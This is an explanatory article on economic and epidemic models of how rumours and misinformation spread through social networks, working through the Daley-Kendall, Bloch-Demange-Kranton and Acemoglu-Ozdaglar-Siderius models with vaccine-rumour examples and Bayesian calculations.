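# Models of rumour and persuasion in which people share a story according to their prior beliefs

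## What does it mean for sharing to depend on prior beliefs?

Models of rumour and persuasion describe how a story spreads through a population and changes people's opinions. Older models mostly treat the story like an infection that passes at a fixed rate from people who have it to people who do not. In newer models, mostly from economics, each person compares the story with her prior beliefs and shares it only if doing so serves her aims. *Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) places the work of three teams in this newer group. In *Rumors and social networks* (Bloch, Demange and Kranton, 2018), people want the group to make the right decision, for example in a vote. In *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024), users like approval and dislike public correction. In *A game-theoretic model of misinformation spread on social networks* (Hsu,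 Ajorlou and Jadbabaie, 2025), users share stories to persuade their followers.

Suppose an article says that a new vaccine is unsafe. It reaches Ruth, who already thought the odds were three to one that the vaccine is unsafe, and Tom, who thought they were three to one that it is safe. Neither can check the article, but both know that about one in three of the outlet's pieces is truthful. Ruth thinks a truthful article would probably say the vaccine is unsafe, so the message makes her trust this one a little more. Tom trusts it less, because he thinks a truthful article would probably say the vaccine is safe. If both of them pass on anything that seems at least 40 per cent likely to be truthful, Ruth shares the article and Tom does not. They have the same standards and the same opinion of the outlet, so their different decisions come only from their prior beliefs.

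The state of the world, or simply the state, is the unknown fact that the story bears on, which in this example is whether the vaccine is safe. A person's prior is what she believes about the state before she meets the story. Her posterior is what she believes after updating on the story by Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence. A story's veracity, which is distinct from the state, is whether the story is truthful or contains misinformation. The network is the set of links along which stories pass from each person to her followers, and a cascade is the spread of a story from a negligible share of the population to a sizeable one.

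### Rumours that pass at a fixed rate

*Rumour models* (1999), a chapter in a textbook on epidemics, traces the first mathematical treatments of rumour to Rapoport and co-workers, from 1948 onwards. The model that most later work builds on is that of Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*. It divides a population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour, spreaders, who are telling it, and stiflers, who know it but have stopped. A spreader who meets an ignorant turns him into a spreader. A spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour concludes that it is stale, and may stop. In the notation of Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, with S ignorants, I spreaders and R stiflers, the number of spreaders changes at the rate

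αSI − βI(I + R),

where α is the rate at which meetings with ignorants make new spreaders and β the rate at which meetings with people in the know silence old ones. Nobody in this model asks whether the rumour is plausible. In the classical version about 20.3 per cent of a large population never hear it, and Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, proved that the share of people spreading it at any one time peaks at about 31 per cent.

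The original rumour model has no epidemic threshold, although textbook accounts often apply one to rumours. In the standard epidemic model, called SIR after its susceptible, infected and recovered groups, infected people recover on their own, so the loss term is γI, where γ is the recovery rate. The infection grows only if αS/γ is greater than one. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is still susceptible. In the rumour model, spreaders stop only when they meet someone who already knows the rumour. At the start almost nobody does, so the loss term is close to zero and the rumour always grows at first, however few people start it. Daley and Kendall warned in their first short note that even the qualitative results of rumour models need not be what the analogy with disease suggests.

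The threshold returns if spreaders can also lose interest unprompted. In *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008) let spreaders forget the rumour, or tire of it, at a rate δ. For a network in which everyone has about k contacts and tells each ignorant contact at a rate λ, they found that the rumour reaches a sizeable share of people only if λk/δ exceeds one. If a spreader has ten contacts, tells each at a rate of 0.05 a day, and loses interest after four days on average (δ = 0.25), then early on she recruits 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2 new spreaders, and the rumour spreads widely. At a rate of 0.02 a day she recruits 0.8, and it fades. The stifling rate does not affect this condition, again because hardly anyone knows the rumour early on.

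By the usual threshold, a story takes off when each person who hears it passes it, on average, to more than one new person. *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) gives the simplest form of this threshold, which multiplies the number of contacts by the probability that a contact becomes a spreader. If the product is one or less, the story is certain to die out. Above one, a large outbreak is possible, but the story can still die out by chance among its first few tellers. The threshold also depends on the shape of the network. Nekovee and colleagues found that the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows when a few people have enormous numbers of links.

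A fixed-rate model can reproduce a modest outbreak. In the SIR model, the share x of the population that an outbreak finally reaches solves x = 1 − e^(−R₀x), which gives about 18 per cent for an R₀ of 1.1 and 58 per cent for 1.5. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticises the SIR model because real misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely, but it overstates the case when it says the model predicts near-universal exposure once R₀ passes one. However, the modeller has to fit the rate to the outbreak afterwards, and has no grounds for saying what it would be for another story, or for the same story in another town.

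### When the rate comes from beliefs

Older models also took some account of belief. Nekovee and colleagues remark that their rate λ depends, loosely speaking, on how urgent or credible the rumour is. *Analysis of the effectiveness of the truth-spreading strategy for inhibiting rumors* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) makes the rate at which one person converts another proportional both to how often she tells him the rumour and to the probability that he believes it. But in both models these quantities are inputs that the modeller chooses, and they do not change.

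Some recent models make sharing depend on prior beliefs only in part. In *How neighbourhood ideology shapes misinformation belief in densely tied social networks* (2026), each person has an ideological intensity between 0 and 1, and each false claim has a degree of ideological charge. People more readily accept claims that suit their worldview, and for a neutral claim the model reduces to ordinary contagion. In *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing*, Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues (2024) derive the probability of sharing from a model of quick two-way choices, in which a person starts with some leaning towards sharing and then gathers noisy evidence until she settles on yes or no. They then work out which leanings let a story go viral. Their "prior" is this initial leaning rather than a probability about the world, and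 everyone on the network has the same one. Nobody in either model considers what others will do with the story.

The full step is to let the rate be the outcome of people's decisions. In a 2019 version of their persuasion model, Hsu, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie, in *A Theory of Misinformation Spread on Social Networks*, write the condition for a cascade in a form that sits neatly beside the old one. A cascade happens if and only if

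(average followers of a person whom the story reaches) × (probability that she forwards it) > 1.

If everyone forwarded every story they received, a story's spread would depend only on the network. In these models, the probability that someone forwards a story depends on the story and on the recipient's prior beliefs.

Suppose that everyone resembles either Ruth or Tom, that everyone has three followers, and that links form without regard to opinion. If half the population are Ruths, each sharer of the article saying the vaccine is unsafe produces 3 × ½ = 1.5 new sharers, and the article can spread widely. If only a quarter are Ruths, each sharer produces 0.75, and the article dies out. If the same outlet then tells this second population that the vaccine is safe, the Toms share that article, each sharer produces 2.25 new sharers, and it spreads. An epidemiologist fitting rates would report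 two "viruses" of very different infectiousness, even though the articles come from the same source and travel over the same links. If links tend to join people with similar priors, which is called homophily, the first article may spread in the second population too. When three in four of a Ruth's followers are also Ruths, she produces 2.25 new sharers, although Ruths are a minority overall.

### How likely is the story to be truthful?

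The figures behind Ruth's and Tom's decisions come from a formula by Acemoglu and colleagues. In their model, the state is either L or R, and a person's prior b is the probability she gives to R. An article carries a message, L or R, and has a reliability r, a public score that reflects things like its source and headline. Reliability determines the chance φ(r) that the article is truthful, before anyone considers its message. The message matches the state with probability p > 1/2 if the article is truthful, and with probability q ≤ 1/2 if it contains misinformation.

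Suppose the message is R. By the reader's lights, a truthful article would carry that message with probability pb + (1 − p)(1 − b): either the state is R and the article has it right, or the state is L and the article, though truthful, points the wrong way. For an article with misinformation the corresponding probability is qb + (1 − q)(1 − b). Bayes' rule weighs the two by how common each kind of article is, and gives the probability π that the article is truthful:

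π = φ(pb + (1 − p)(1 − b)) / [φ(pb + (1 − p)(1 − b)) + (1 − φ)(qb + (1 − q)(1 − b))].

To get the numbers in the example, let R stand for "unsafe" and set p = 1, so that truthful articles always have the state right; q = ½, so that misinformation is no better than a coin toss; and φ = ⅓. The top of the fraction becomes b/3. The bottom becomes b/3 + ⅔ × ½, or (b + 1)/3. So

π = b / (1 + b).

Ruth's prior of ¾ gives a probability of 3/7, about 43 per cent, that an article saying "unsafe" is truthful. Tom's prior of ¼ gives 1/5. Counting articles gives the same results. Of 24 articles from this outlet, 8 are truthful and 16 are not. Ruth expects 6 of the 8 truthful articles and 8 of the other 16 to say "unsafe", so she expects 6 of those 14 to be truthful. Tom expects 2 truthful articles and 8 others to say it, so he expects 2 of those 10 to be truthful.

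Since p is always larger than q, π rises with b, so people trust an article more when its message agrees with what they already believe. Even a reader who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, without bias or wishful thinking, will trust a source less when it contradicts her, because the contradiction is some evidence that the source is wrong. A reader whose prior is exactly one half learns nothing about the article's veracity from its message, so her trust in it stays at ⅓.

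For a given standard for sharing, the formula also gives a sharing cutoff, the prior at which a person is indifferent between sharing and not sharing. With a standard of 40 per cent, b/(1 + b) = 0.4 gives a cutoff of b = ⅔, and everyone with a higher prior shares. A better source lowers the cutoff. If half of the outlet's articles were truthful, Ruth would put the chance at 3/5 and Tom at 1/3, so only Ruth would share. If two thirds were truthful, their estimates would be 3/4 and 1/2, and both would share. In a population made up only of Ruths and Toms, sharing would therefore jump from the Ruths alone to everybody when the truthful fraction of the outlet's articles passes 4/7, the point at which Tom's estimate reaches 40 per cent, rather than rise smoothly with the quality of the source.

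### Believing the claim, believing the story, expecting others to believe it

In the example, believing that the vaccine is unsafe is different from believing the article. If the vaccine is unsafe, this outlet will report that it is unsafe with probability ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔, and if it is safe, the outlet will still report that it is unsafe with probability ⅓. An "unsafe" article therefore doubles any reader's odds that the vaccine is unsafe, and the two readers end up as follows.

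| Probability that | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| the vaccine is unsafe, before reading | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| the vaccine is unsafe, after reading | 6/7 | 2/5 |
| the article is truthful, before its message | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| the article is truthful, after its message | 3/7 | 1/5 |

Ruth is now 86 per cent sure of the claim but still thinks the article is more likely than not to be misinformation. These beliefs are consistent because an unreliable article can still reach the right conclusion. Even a reader who was certain that the vaccine is unsafe would still see a 50 per cent chance that the article was misinformation. Tom's belief in the claim rises from 25 to 40 per cent after he reads the article, even though his trust in the article falls. Researchers would miss this if they asked people only whether they agreed with a headline, or only whether they thought the article was accurate.

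Sharing can also depend on what a person expects others to believe, which depends on their priors rather than hers. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, part of a user's payoff from sharing depends on whether the article is truthful, so her own estimate π matters. The other part depends on how many followers reshare the article and how many object to it, which her estimate doesn't affect. If all Tom's followers have priors like Ruth's, he may benefit from sharing an article that he thinks is 80% likely to be misinformation. Ruth may likewise keep quiet about an article she half trusts if her followers all have priors like Tom's.

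Veracity plays a smaller role in the other two models. In Bloch and colleagues' model, a message reports the state, so believing the message means believing the claim. In the 2019 model by Hsu and colleagues, everyone gives the news the same weight when updating, whatever their prior. Priors matter in that model because they determine whose beliefs the news would change, and in which direction.

### Common priors, equilibrium, and what others do

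Priors may be common to all or differ between people. Bloch and colleagues assume a common prior, which everyone knows to be common. Two people with the same information then hold the same belief about the state, so if one passes a rumour on and the other blocks it, they must differ in what they want or in where the rumour reached them. Acemoglu and colleagues let priors differ, as do Hsu and colleagues, and people can then still disagree however much they read in common. Ruth's odds on "unsafe" were nine times Tom's before the article (3 against ⅓) and are still nine times his afterwards (6 against ⅔). In both models with differing priors, people know how priors are distributed in the population but not any particular follower's prior.

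The value of sharing often depends on what others do, so none of the three teams can work out one person's choice in isolation. They look for an equilibrium, which is a sharing rule for each person such that nobody could do better by changing only their own rule, and everyone's beliefs follow from those rules by Bayes' rule. The requirement on beliefs matters when people can lie, because how much a listener should infer from "the vaccine is unsafe" depends on who would have said it if the vaccine were safe.

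Sharing decisions are strategic complements if people are more willing to share when others do. This is true in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where users are rewarded each time a follower reshares a story they shared. Strategic complements can produce more than one equilibrium. If each member of a group would share a story only when she expects at least half of her followers to share it too, then the same story and the same priors can lead either everyone or no one to share.

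Sharing decisions are strategic substitutes if a person is less inclined to share when others do. In Hsu and colleagues' 2019 model, sharing reduces a person's utility by a fixed amount, and she has less reason to accept that loss when many of her followers have already received the news from someone else. Decisions to check a story can also be substitutes. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the substitution in Papanastasiou's 2020 model to the utility people lose by inspecting an article. In *Rumor investigation in networks*, Fu and Yang found that a person investigates a rumour only when an intermediate number of her neighbours do. She free-rides when many of them investigate, and she also stands by when few do.

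## When do truth-seekers pass on a rumour that may be false?

People who care only about the truth still pass on a rumour if they think it is more likely to be true than false, even when they know a liar may have started it. Bloch and colleagues built their model around this idea.

Suppose a town must decide whether to withdraw a vaccine, which is unsafe in state 1 and safe in state 0. All residents give state 1 the same prior probability π. Unbiased residents want to withdraw the vaccine only if it is unsafe, and since π is below ½, they would keep it without any news. Biased residents want to withdraw it in either state, perhaps because they would profit. At most one resident, drawn at random, learns the true state with certainty, and nobody else knows who she is. She can tell her neighbours "unsafe" or "safe", or keep quiet. Anyone who hears a message either relays it to all her neighbours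 or blocks it, but cannot alter it. The network of neighbours is a tree, so exactly one route joins any two people.

The residents then vote, and the chance of withdrawal equals the share of votes for it. This rule is less natural than majority voting, but it keeps the model simple. Each vote changes the chance of withdrawal by the same amount however the others vote, so an unbiased person votes for the decision she thinks is more likely to be right. Under majority rule, her vote would matter only in a tie, and she would have to work out what a tie implied about the others' information. An unbiased person also wants others to vote for the right decision, so she relays "unsafe" if she thinks it at least as likely to be true as false.

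### How many liars she will tolerate

A biased person who learns the state always says "unsafe", and she relays only that message. An unbiased person who learns the state tells the truth. The message "safe" is always true because only an unbiased person would start it.

The message "unsafe" could be a lie. Take an unbiased resident who hears it from one of her neighbours, and let b be the share of biased agents among all the people whose message could have reached her through that neighbour, including the neighbour herself. Each of these people is equally likely to be the one who learned the state. If the vaccine is unsafe, any of them would have said so. If it is safe, only the biased agents would have said "unsafe", and they make up a share b. Bayes' rule then gives her posterior that the vaccine is unsafe:

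π / (π + (1 − π)b) = π / (b + (1 − b)π).

This is at least ½ when π is at least (1 − π)b, so she relays the rumour if

b ≤ π / (1 − π).

The right-hand side is the prior odds that the vaccine is unsafe. With a prior of ¼, the odds are one to three, so she shares the rumour if at most one in three possible sources is biased. With a prior of 0.45, the limit rises to about four in five, because she already thinks the claim is almost as likely to be true as false and needs little support for it. Equivalently, she shares the rumour if her prior is at least b/(1 + b).

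She can relay many false rumours under this rule. If her prior is ¼ and a quarter of the possible sources are biased, her posterior is 4/7, so three in seven of the "unsafe" messages that reach her this way are false. She passes them all on because blocking them would suppress more true warnings than false ones. The town also cannot reach an equilibrium in which every message is true, because if residents believed every warning, a biased agent would have even more reason to invent one.

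### Eight people in a line

Bloch and colleagues illustrate the condition with eight people standing in a line, of whom only person 5 is biased. When person 4 hears "unsafe" from person 5, the rumour could have started with any of persons 5 to 8, one of whom is biased. Person 4 therefore relays it only if her prior π satisfies π/(1 − π) ≥ ¼, which means π must be at least 1/5. Everyone else needs a lower prior. Person 6, for example, has five possible sources when she hears the rumour from person 5, and only one of them is biased, so she needs a prior of only 1/6. If the prior is at least 1/5, then, every unbiased person relays everything she hears, which Bloch and colleagues call full communication.

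If the prior is slightly lower, say 0.18 (odds of about 0.22), the rumour can travel in one direction only. Person 4 blocks "unsafe" when it comes from person 5, because a quarter of the possible sources are biased, but person 6 still relays it, because only a fifth of her possible sources are. A warning that starts with person 1 therefore reaches person 8, but one that starts with person 8 stops at person 4. "Safe" cannot get from the right-hand side to the left either, because person 5 blocks it. Persons 1 to 4 therefore learn nothing from the other half of the line, even when someone there has a true warning to give.

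### Removing the links that nobody would believe

When full communication fails, one blocked link changes what people further along should believe, because it shortens their list of possible sources. Bloch and colleagues handle this with an algorithm that treats each link as two one-way links and deletes some of them:

1. For every one-way link into an unbiased person, find the share of biased agents among the possible sources behind it. Mark the link if the share is above π/(1 − π).
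2. Choose a marked link that has no other marked link behind it, and delete it. The person at its end would not believe "unsafe" even if everyone behind the link passed everything on.
3. Strike the people behind the deleted link from the lists of possible sources further along, and work out the shares again.
4. Repeat until no marked links remain.

Suppose that persons 4 and 5 are biased and the prior is 1/5, so that the limit is 1/4. Among the links that carry messages leftwards, the link from person 4 to person 3 has two biased agents among five possible sources, the link from 3 to 2 has two among six, and the link from 2 to 1 has two among seven. All three shares are above 1/4, so all three links start out marked. The link from 4 to 3 is removed first because it is the only one with no other marked link behind it. Person 3, who is honest, is then the only possible source of a message from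 3 to 2, and the other two links lose their marks. On the right, the link from 5 to 6 is removed in the same way and the rest survive. Persons 1 to 3 can then trust one another completely, as can persons 6 to 8, but no believable warning can pass from one group to the other.

The order of deletion does not affect the result. Every deleted link runs from a biased agent to an unbiased person. If a marked link starts from an unbiased person, she is one of the possible sources and lowers the biased share, so the share must be even higher behind at least one of the links leading into her. That link is also marked, and the algorithm deals with it first. Two unbiased neighbours therefore always listen to each other.

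In a larger example, Bloch and colleagues generated a random tree of 20 people and set the prior at 2/7, which puts the limit at two biased sources in five. The algorithm deletes only three links. Two of them lead from biased agents to person 3, who is unbiased. Her own link to person 1 had four biased agents among its nine sources, which was over the limit. Once she ignores those two neighbours, the share falls to two in seven and person 1 can believe her.

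The network thus filters messages for person 1 in the line, who does not have to judge the biased agents herself because person 3 has already stopped their messages. Bloch and colleagues proved that "unsafe" does not pass along a deleted link in any equilibrium. They also proved that no other equilibrium gives unbiased people a higher expected payoff than the one in which unbiased people use all the remaining links.

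### Telling everyone at once

The filter depends on people knowing which neighbour a message came from. Bloch and colleagues also consider a public broadcast, in which the person who learns the state sends one anonymous message to the whole town. The condition for belief is the same, except that b is now the share of biased agents among all the other residents. Everyone hears the same message and has the same prior, so either all unbiased listeners believe it or none do. A situation in which only some unbiased people would broadcast the truth cannot last either, because a quiet one who learned the state could improve the decision by speaking up.

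When one of eight people is biased, an unbiased listener faces one biased agent among seven others, so broadcasting works at any prior of 1/8 or more. Full communication on the line needed a prior of at least 1/5, because a biased agent's neighbours face a more concentrated risk than the town as a whole. When the agents at places 4 and 5 are biased, broadcasting works at any prior of 2/9 or more, and full communication on the line works at 2/7 or more. Below 2/9, a broadcast changes nobody's vote, but members of the two groups of three at the ends of the line can still inform each other.

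When the prior is between 2/9 and 2/7, the line gives better decisions than broadcasting, even though everyone believes every broadcast message and some people on the line block messages. For example, if the prior is ¼ and someone is certain to learn the state, the town makes the wrong decision with probability 0.33 under broadcasting and 0.30 on the line. Unbiased people on the line ignore only groups of sources whose warnings would mislead them more often than help them. Bloch and colleagues rank full communication above partial communication for unbiased people, but this ranking does not carry over to comparisons between broadcasting and the line.

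### Why a second biased agent can hurt the first

In models where opinions spread at a fixed rate, a larger number of biased agents always has more influence. Bloch and colleagues note that the same is true of models with other fixed rules for adopting opinions. In *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (2009), for example, two ordinary people who meet both move to the average of their beliefs, without asking why the other holds hers. When listeners do ask, turning an unbiased person into a biased agent adds a guaranteed vote for withdrawal and someone who would start the rumour in either state. But it also makes other people more likely to block the rumour, which can outweigh those two gains.

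This example returns to the line, with a prior of ¼ and someone certain to learn the state. A biased agent's expected loss is the probability that the town keeps the vaccine. If person 5 is the only biased agent, everyone believes the rumour. People vote to keep the vaccine only if it is safe (probability ¾) and an unbiased person learns this (probability ⅞). Seven of the eight then vote to keep it, so the expected loss is ¾ × ⅞ × ⅞, or about 0.57.

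If person 4 is also biased, persons 3 and 6 each have two biased agents among five possible sources. This is above the limit of one in three, so they stop believing warnings from the middle. If the vaccine is safe, all six unbiased people now vote to keep it, regardless of who learns the state, and it stays with probability ¾. If it is unsafe, the news reaches at most one of the two groups of three, and the vaccine stays with probability 0.47 on average. Weighted by the prior, the biased agents' expected loss is ¾ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0.47, or about 0.68, so they are worse off than before despite gaining a vote and another possible liar.

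This result depends on where the second biased agent stands. If the two stand at places 3 and 6, biased agents never make up more than a third of an unbiased person's possible sources, and full communication still occurs. The table compares the three arrangements. In it, a listener who thinks the rumour is equally likely to be true or false counts as a believer.

| Biased agents (prior ¼) | Chance that the town keeps the vaccine | Chance of a wrong decision |
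|---|---|---|
| Person 5 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Persons 4 and 5 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Persons 3 and 6 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Two biased agents do much better than one when they are apart in the network, but worse when they are together. Bloch and colleagues proved that, in any tree network, unbiased people lose from the extra biased agent in either case. They lose less when the two are together, because the pair is easier to ignore.

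The prior matters as much as where the biased agents are placed. Once the prior reaches 2/7, there is full communication even with two biased agents next to each other, and the second one becomes helpful. The expected loss drops from about 0.67 just below 2/7 to about 0.40 at 2/7.

Someone who wants to plant biased agents along a line should therefore space them evenly, and should limit their number if every message is to get through. The 2014 paper's printed formula for this limit does not match its proof, which supports the condition (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ π/(1 − π) for k biased agents among n people. At a prior of π = ¼, this allows at most two biased agents in a line of eight. Other models set a minimum instead. In *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies* (2025), partisans who want to teach the rest of a network a falsehood must make up at least about 15 per cent of it.

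### How much depends on the assumptions

The filter relies most on residents knowing who is biased and where they are in the network. Suppose they knew only that one of their seven fellow residents was biased. A warning would then seem equally trustworthy whichever direction it came from, and the line would behave like a broadcast, with everyone believing every warning or nobody believing any. People often know the leanings of their friends, but seldom those of more distant contacts. Bloch and colleagues leave this case to later research, but suggest that people with partial knowledge would rely on general patterns, such as the tendency of biased agents to have biased neighbours.

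The model also unrealistically assumes that an unbiased person who learns the state is never mistaken, so the only false rumours are lies. If whoever receives the news gets it wrong one time in ten, listeners tolerate fewer biased agents. With a prior of ¼, the largest share of biased agents a listener would tolerate among the possible sources falls from a third to three in thirteen, about 23 per cent. Person 4, with one biased agent among four sources, would then start to block the rumour.

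Bloch and colleagues also assume that only one person learns anything, so nobody can compare two independent reports. Gieczewski (2021), in *Verifiable Communication on Networks*, lets several people learn the state and pass on hard evidence, such as a link to a video. They cannot lie, but they can pretend to know nothing and can choose which neighbours to tell. He too finds one-way communication. In densely linked networks, people who think ahead split into like-minded groups, and information passes between the groups in only one direction. But in his model the sender keeps quiet because her neighbour might pass the evidence on to people she would rather leave uninformed, whereas in Bloch and colleagues' model the listener doubts the message. An observer who saw only where the news stopped could not tell which had happened, though a fact-check would help only if the listener doubted the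 message.

Real social networks are full of loops, so a rumour can reach someone by several routes. Bloch and colleagues extend their full-communication result to such networks by assuming that people react only the first time they hear a rumour and draw no conclusions from hearing it again. The rumour could then have started only with people whose shortest path to the listener runs through the neighbour who told her. Bloch and colleagues do not extend the link-removal algorithm in the same way. The shape of the network may matter more when many people hold private information. In *Who Says What*, Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study people who want their actions to match both their own ideal and their neighbours' actions. They find that communication can stay coarse in a star, a tree in which everyone is linked only to one central person, but become almost fully informative when everyone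 is linked to everyone else.

Even if all the assumptions hold, people may fail to reach the good equilibrium. Take five people in a line with a biased agent in the middle and a prior of 0.3. Full communication is possible, because person 4 has at most one biased agent among three possible sources. But if person 2 does not relay person 1's warnings, the only possible sources are persons 2 and 3. One of those two is biased, so person 4 stops believing warnings from that side. Since person 4 isn't listening, person 2 has no reason to start relaying. Relaying is a strategic complement here, meaning that each person has less reason to relay if the other does not. In this example, the chance of a wrong decision rises only slightly, from about 25 to 27 per cent. At the extreme, there is also an equilibrium in which unbiased people never say anything and nobody listens. Bloch and colleagues rule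 out such failures by requiring people to relay whatever they think is more likely true than false. This leaves a single equilibrium, but it assumes the cooperation that was in doubt.

If some biased agents want to keep the vaccine whatever the state and others want to withdraw it, each camp blocks the other's message, so a listener can leave the opposing camp out when she counts possible sources. Unbiased agents then pass on "unsafe" only if the share of biased agents who favour withdrawal is at most π/(1 − π). They pass on "safe" only if the share who favour keeping the vaccine is at most (1 − π)/π, which is always true when π is below ½. With only one camp, silence can only make the vaccine look safer, because the biased agents suppress only good news. The effect of silence when there are two camps depends on a person's position in the network. Bloch and colleagues give an example with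 nine people, in which three biased agents favour keeping the vaccine and one favours withdrawal. If the prior is 0.4 and someone is certain to have learned the state, four of the five unbiased people should take silence as a bad sign and raise their belief that the vaccine is unsafe to between 0.62 and 0.67. The fifth, whose only neighbour is the biased agent who favours withdrawal, should lower hers to 0.36, so she votes to keep the vaccine while the other four vote to withdraw it.

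Squintani (2025), in *Strategic Disclosure in Networks*, finds that when verifiable information passes through intermediaries to a single decision maker, she learns all of it only if all the intermediaries are biased in the same direction relative to her.

The 2018 article by Bloch and colleagues appears to keep the main results of the working paper. Its abstract includes both the filter and the possibility that biased agents gain by limiting their number. The open-access copy filed under the article is still the manuscript of March 2014. Gieczewski describes the 2018 model as one in which people cannot adjust their messages according to who informed them. This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 model, where person 4 blocks a warning from person 5 that she would relay if it came from person 3. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020) summarises the 2018 article in a way that matches the 2014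 model, with people blocking messages from parts of the network that contain many partisans.

The assumption that all residents share the same prior most limits what the model can explain. If priors differed, each resident would have her own limit on the share of biased sources. Someone with a prior of 0.4 would tolerate up to two-thirds of possible sources being biased, and someone with a prior of 0.1 only one-ninth. A rumour could then stop at a sceptic even where few sources are biased, and spread freely among credulous residents even where many are.

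## How do approval and the risk of being called out affect sharing?

People may share a story they doubt because they hope for approval, or hold back one they half believe because they fear being corrected in public. Acemoglu and colleagues built their model on these two motives. Its users have different priors, and there is no vote for them to influence.

### Three actions and their payoffs

A platform shows an article to one user. She sees its message, L or R, and its reliability r, but not its veracity. She can share the article, ignore it, or dislike it, which means publicly calling it out as misinformation. If she shares it, it passes to all her followers, who face the same choice. If she ignores or dislikes it, it goes no further along that route. A dislike also hurts whoever shared the article with her.

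| Action | If the article is truthful | If it contains misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 |
| Dislike | −c̃ | ũ − c̃ |
| Share | u + κS − dD | −c + κS − dD |

S is the number of her followers who share the article, and D is the number who dislike it. She gains κ from each reshare and loses d in reputation from each dislike, and κ is higher for sensational content. Calling out an article takes an effort c̃ and brings a satisfaction ũ, larger than c̃, if the article is misinformation. All the parameters are positive.

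If she puts the chance that the article is truthful at π, her expected payoffs are

- sharing: (u + c)π − c + κE[S] − dE[D]
- disliking: ũ(1 − π) − c̃
- ignoring: 0,

where E[S] and E[D] are the numbers of reshares and dislikes she expects. The model's results stay the same if reshares please her only when the article is truthful and dislikes hurt only when it is not.

### Two cutoffs

Suppose the message is R, which stands for "the vaccine is unsafe". A user with a higher prior on R gives the article a higher π, which raises her payoff from sharing it and lowers her payoff from disliking it. Her payoff from ignoring it stays at zero, and the reactions she expects do not depend on her own prior. So if one user shares the article, anyone in the same network position with a higher prior shares it too. Likewise, if one user dislikes it, anyone in the same position with a lower prior also dislikes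 it. Every equilibrium therefore has two cutoffs for each user. She dislikes the article if her prior is below the lower cutoff, shares it if her prior is above the upper one, and ignores it in between.

She prefers disliking to ignoring when π < 1 − c̃/ũ, and sharing to ignoring when

π > (c − κE[S] + dE[D]) / (u + c).

Other people's behaviour enters only the condition for sharing.

In their worked example, Acemoglu and colleagues set u, c and ũ to 1, c̃ to ⅔, and both κ and d to 1/(2N), where N is the number of users. If the article comes from the outlet in the vaccine example, one third of whose articles are truthful, then π = b/(1 + b) for a reader with prior b. A user dislikes the article if π is below ⅓, which means that her prior is below ½. If nobody reacted to what she shared, she would share only if π were above ½, but even a reader who is certain that the vaccine is unsafe has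 a π of only ½. All the sharing therefore depends on approval. If a user has N/2 followers and all of them reshare, the approval is worth ¼ to her, and the required π drops to ⅜. She then shares the article if her prior is above 0.6 and ignores it if her prior is between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Why sharing encourages more sharing

Sharing decisions are strategic complements here, both because users enjoy reshares and because each user expects fewer rebukes for sharing an article if others become slower to dislike it.

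Because of the complementarity, there is an equilibrium with the most sharing and one with the least, and any other equilibrium lies between them. If everyone starts by sharing everything and each user then chooses her best response, some will decline to share. This reduces the approval available to the rest, so a few more decline, and so on. Each round can only reduce sharing, so the process settles at the equilibrium with the most sharing. If everyone instead starts by disliking everything, the same process leads up to the equilibrium with the least sharing.

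Acemoglu and colleagues proved that sharing in both extreme equilibria increases with reliability and with κ, and decreases with d. Unreliable articles therefore spread less, other things equal. Yet there is evidence that false stories often spread widely, and they suggest this is because some articles have low reliability but a high κ, since sensational content is often unreliable.

Users in this model learn nothing from someone's decision to share an article with them. Nobody has private information about the vaccine, so a share reveals only the sharer's prior, and someone with a different prior has no reason to treat that as evidence. In Bloch and colleagues' model, by contrast, it matters a great deal which neighbour a rumour comes from. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) draws a similar contrast with its own model, in which the mix of stories already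 on the platform affects how much attention users pay to the next one. Chance events early on can therefore have lasting effects in that model.

Whether sharing decisions are complements depends on which followers are counted in S. In this model, a user gets credit for every follower who shares, including those who already had the article from someone else. If users got no credit for those followers, sharing decisions could become substitutes, as they are in Hsu and colleagues' model. Acemoglu and colleagues defend their choice with evidence from Facebook that feedback from peers makes people post more.

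### Ruth among Ruths, and Ruth among everyone

The example has a large number of users, N. Half have Ruth's prior of ¾ and half have Tom's prior of ¼. As before, they estimate the probability that the article saying "unsafe" is truthful as 3/7 and 1/5, respectively.

Tom never shares this article. Even if all N users reshared it, his payoff from sharing would be 2/5 − 1 + ½ = −0.1. Disliking it gives him 4/5 − ⅔, or about 0.13, so he dislikes it whenever it reaches him.

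Ruth's decision depends on who follows her. On the article's merits alone, she expects to lose 1/7, or about 0.14, by sharing it, because she thinks it is slightly more likely than not to be misinformation. If her followers are the N/2 Ruths and all of them reshare, their approval adds ¼, and she gains about 0.11 by sharing. If everyone follows her, the N/2 Toms also see the article and dislike it. Their dislikes exactly cancel the Ruths' approval, so she would again lose about 0.14 and ignores the article. The other Ruths reason the same way, and nobody in the mixed network shares it.

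The paper describes truth and misinformation as equally likely in this example but uses a reliability score of ⅓, which means that one article in three is truthful. If half the articles were truthful, Tom's estimate would rise to ⅓ and he would gain about 0.17 by sharing when everyone else did, so the article would spread to the whole mixed network.

The like-minded network has a second equilibrium, in which no Ruth shares. If Ruth expects no other Ruth to share, she expects no approval and a loss of 0.14 from sharing, so she stays silent. She gains by sharing only if she expects more than four-sevenths of the other Ruths to share.

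Ruth stays quiet in the mixed network because sharing could hurt her reputation. If a dislike hurt her less than 3/7 as much as a reshare pleased her, she would share in front of the Toms as well.
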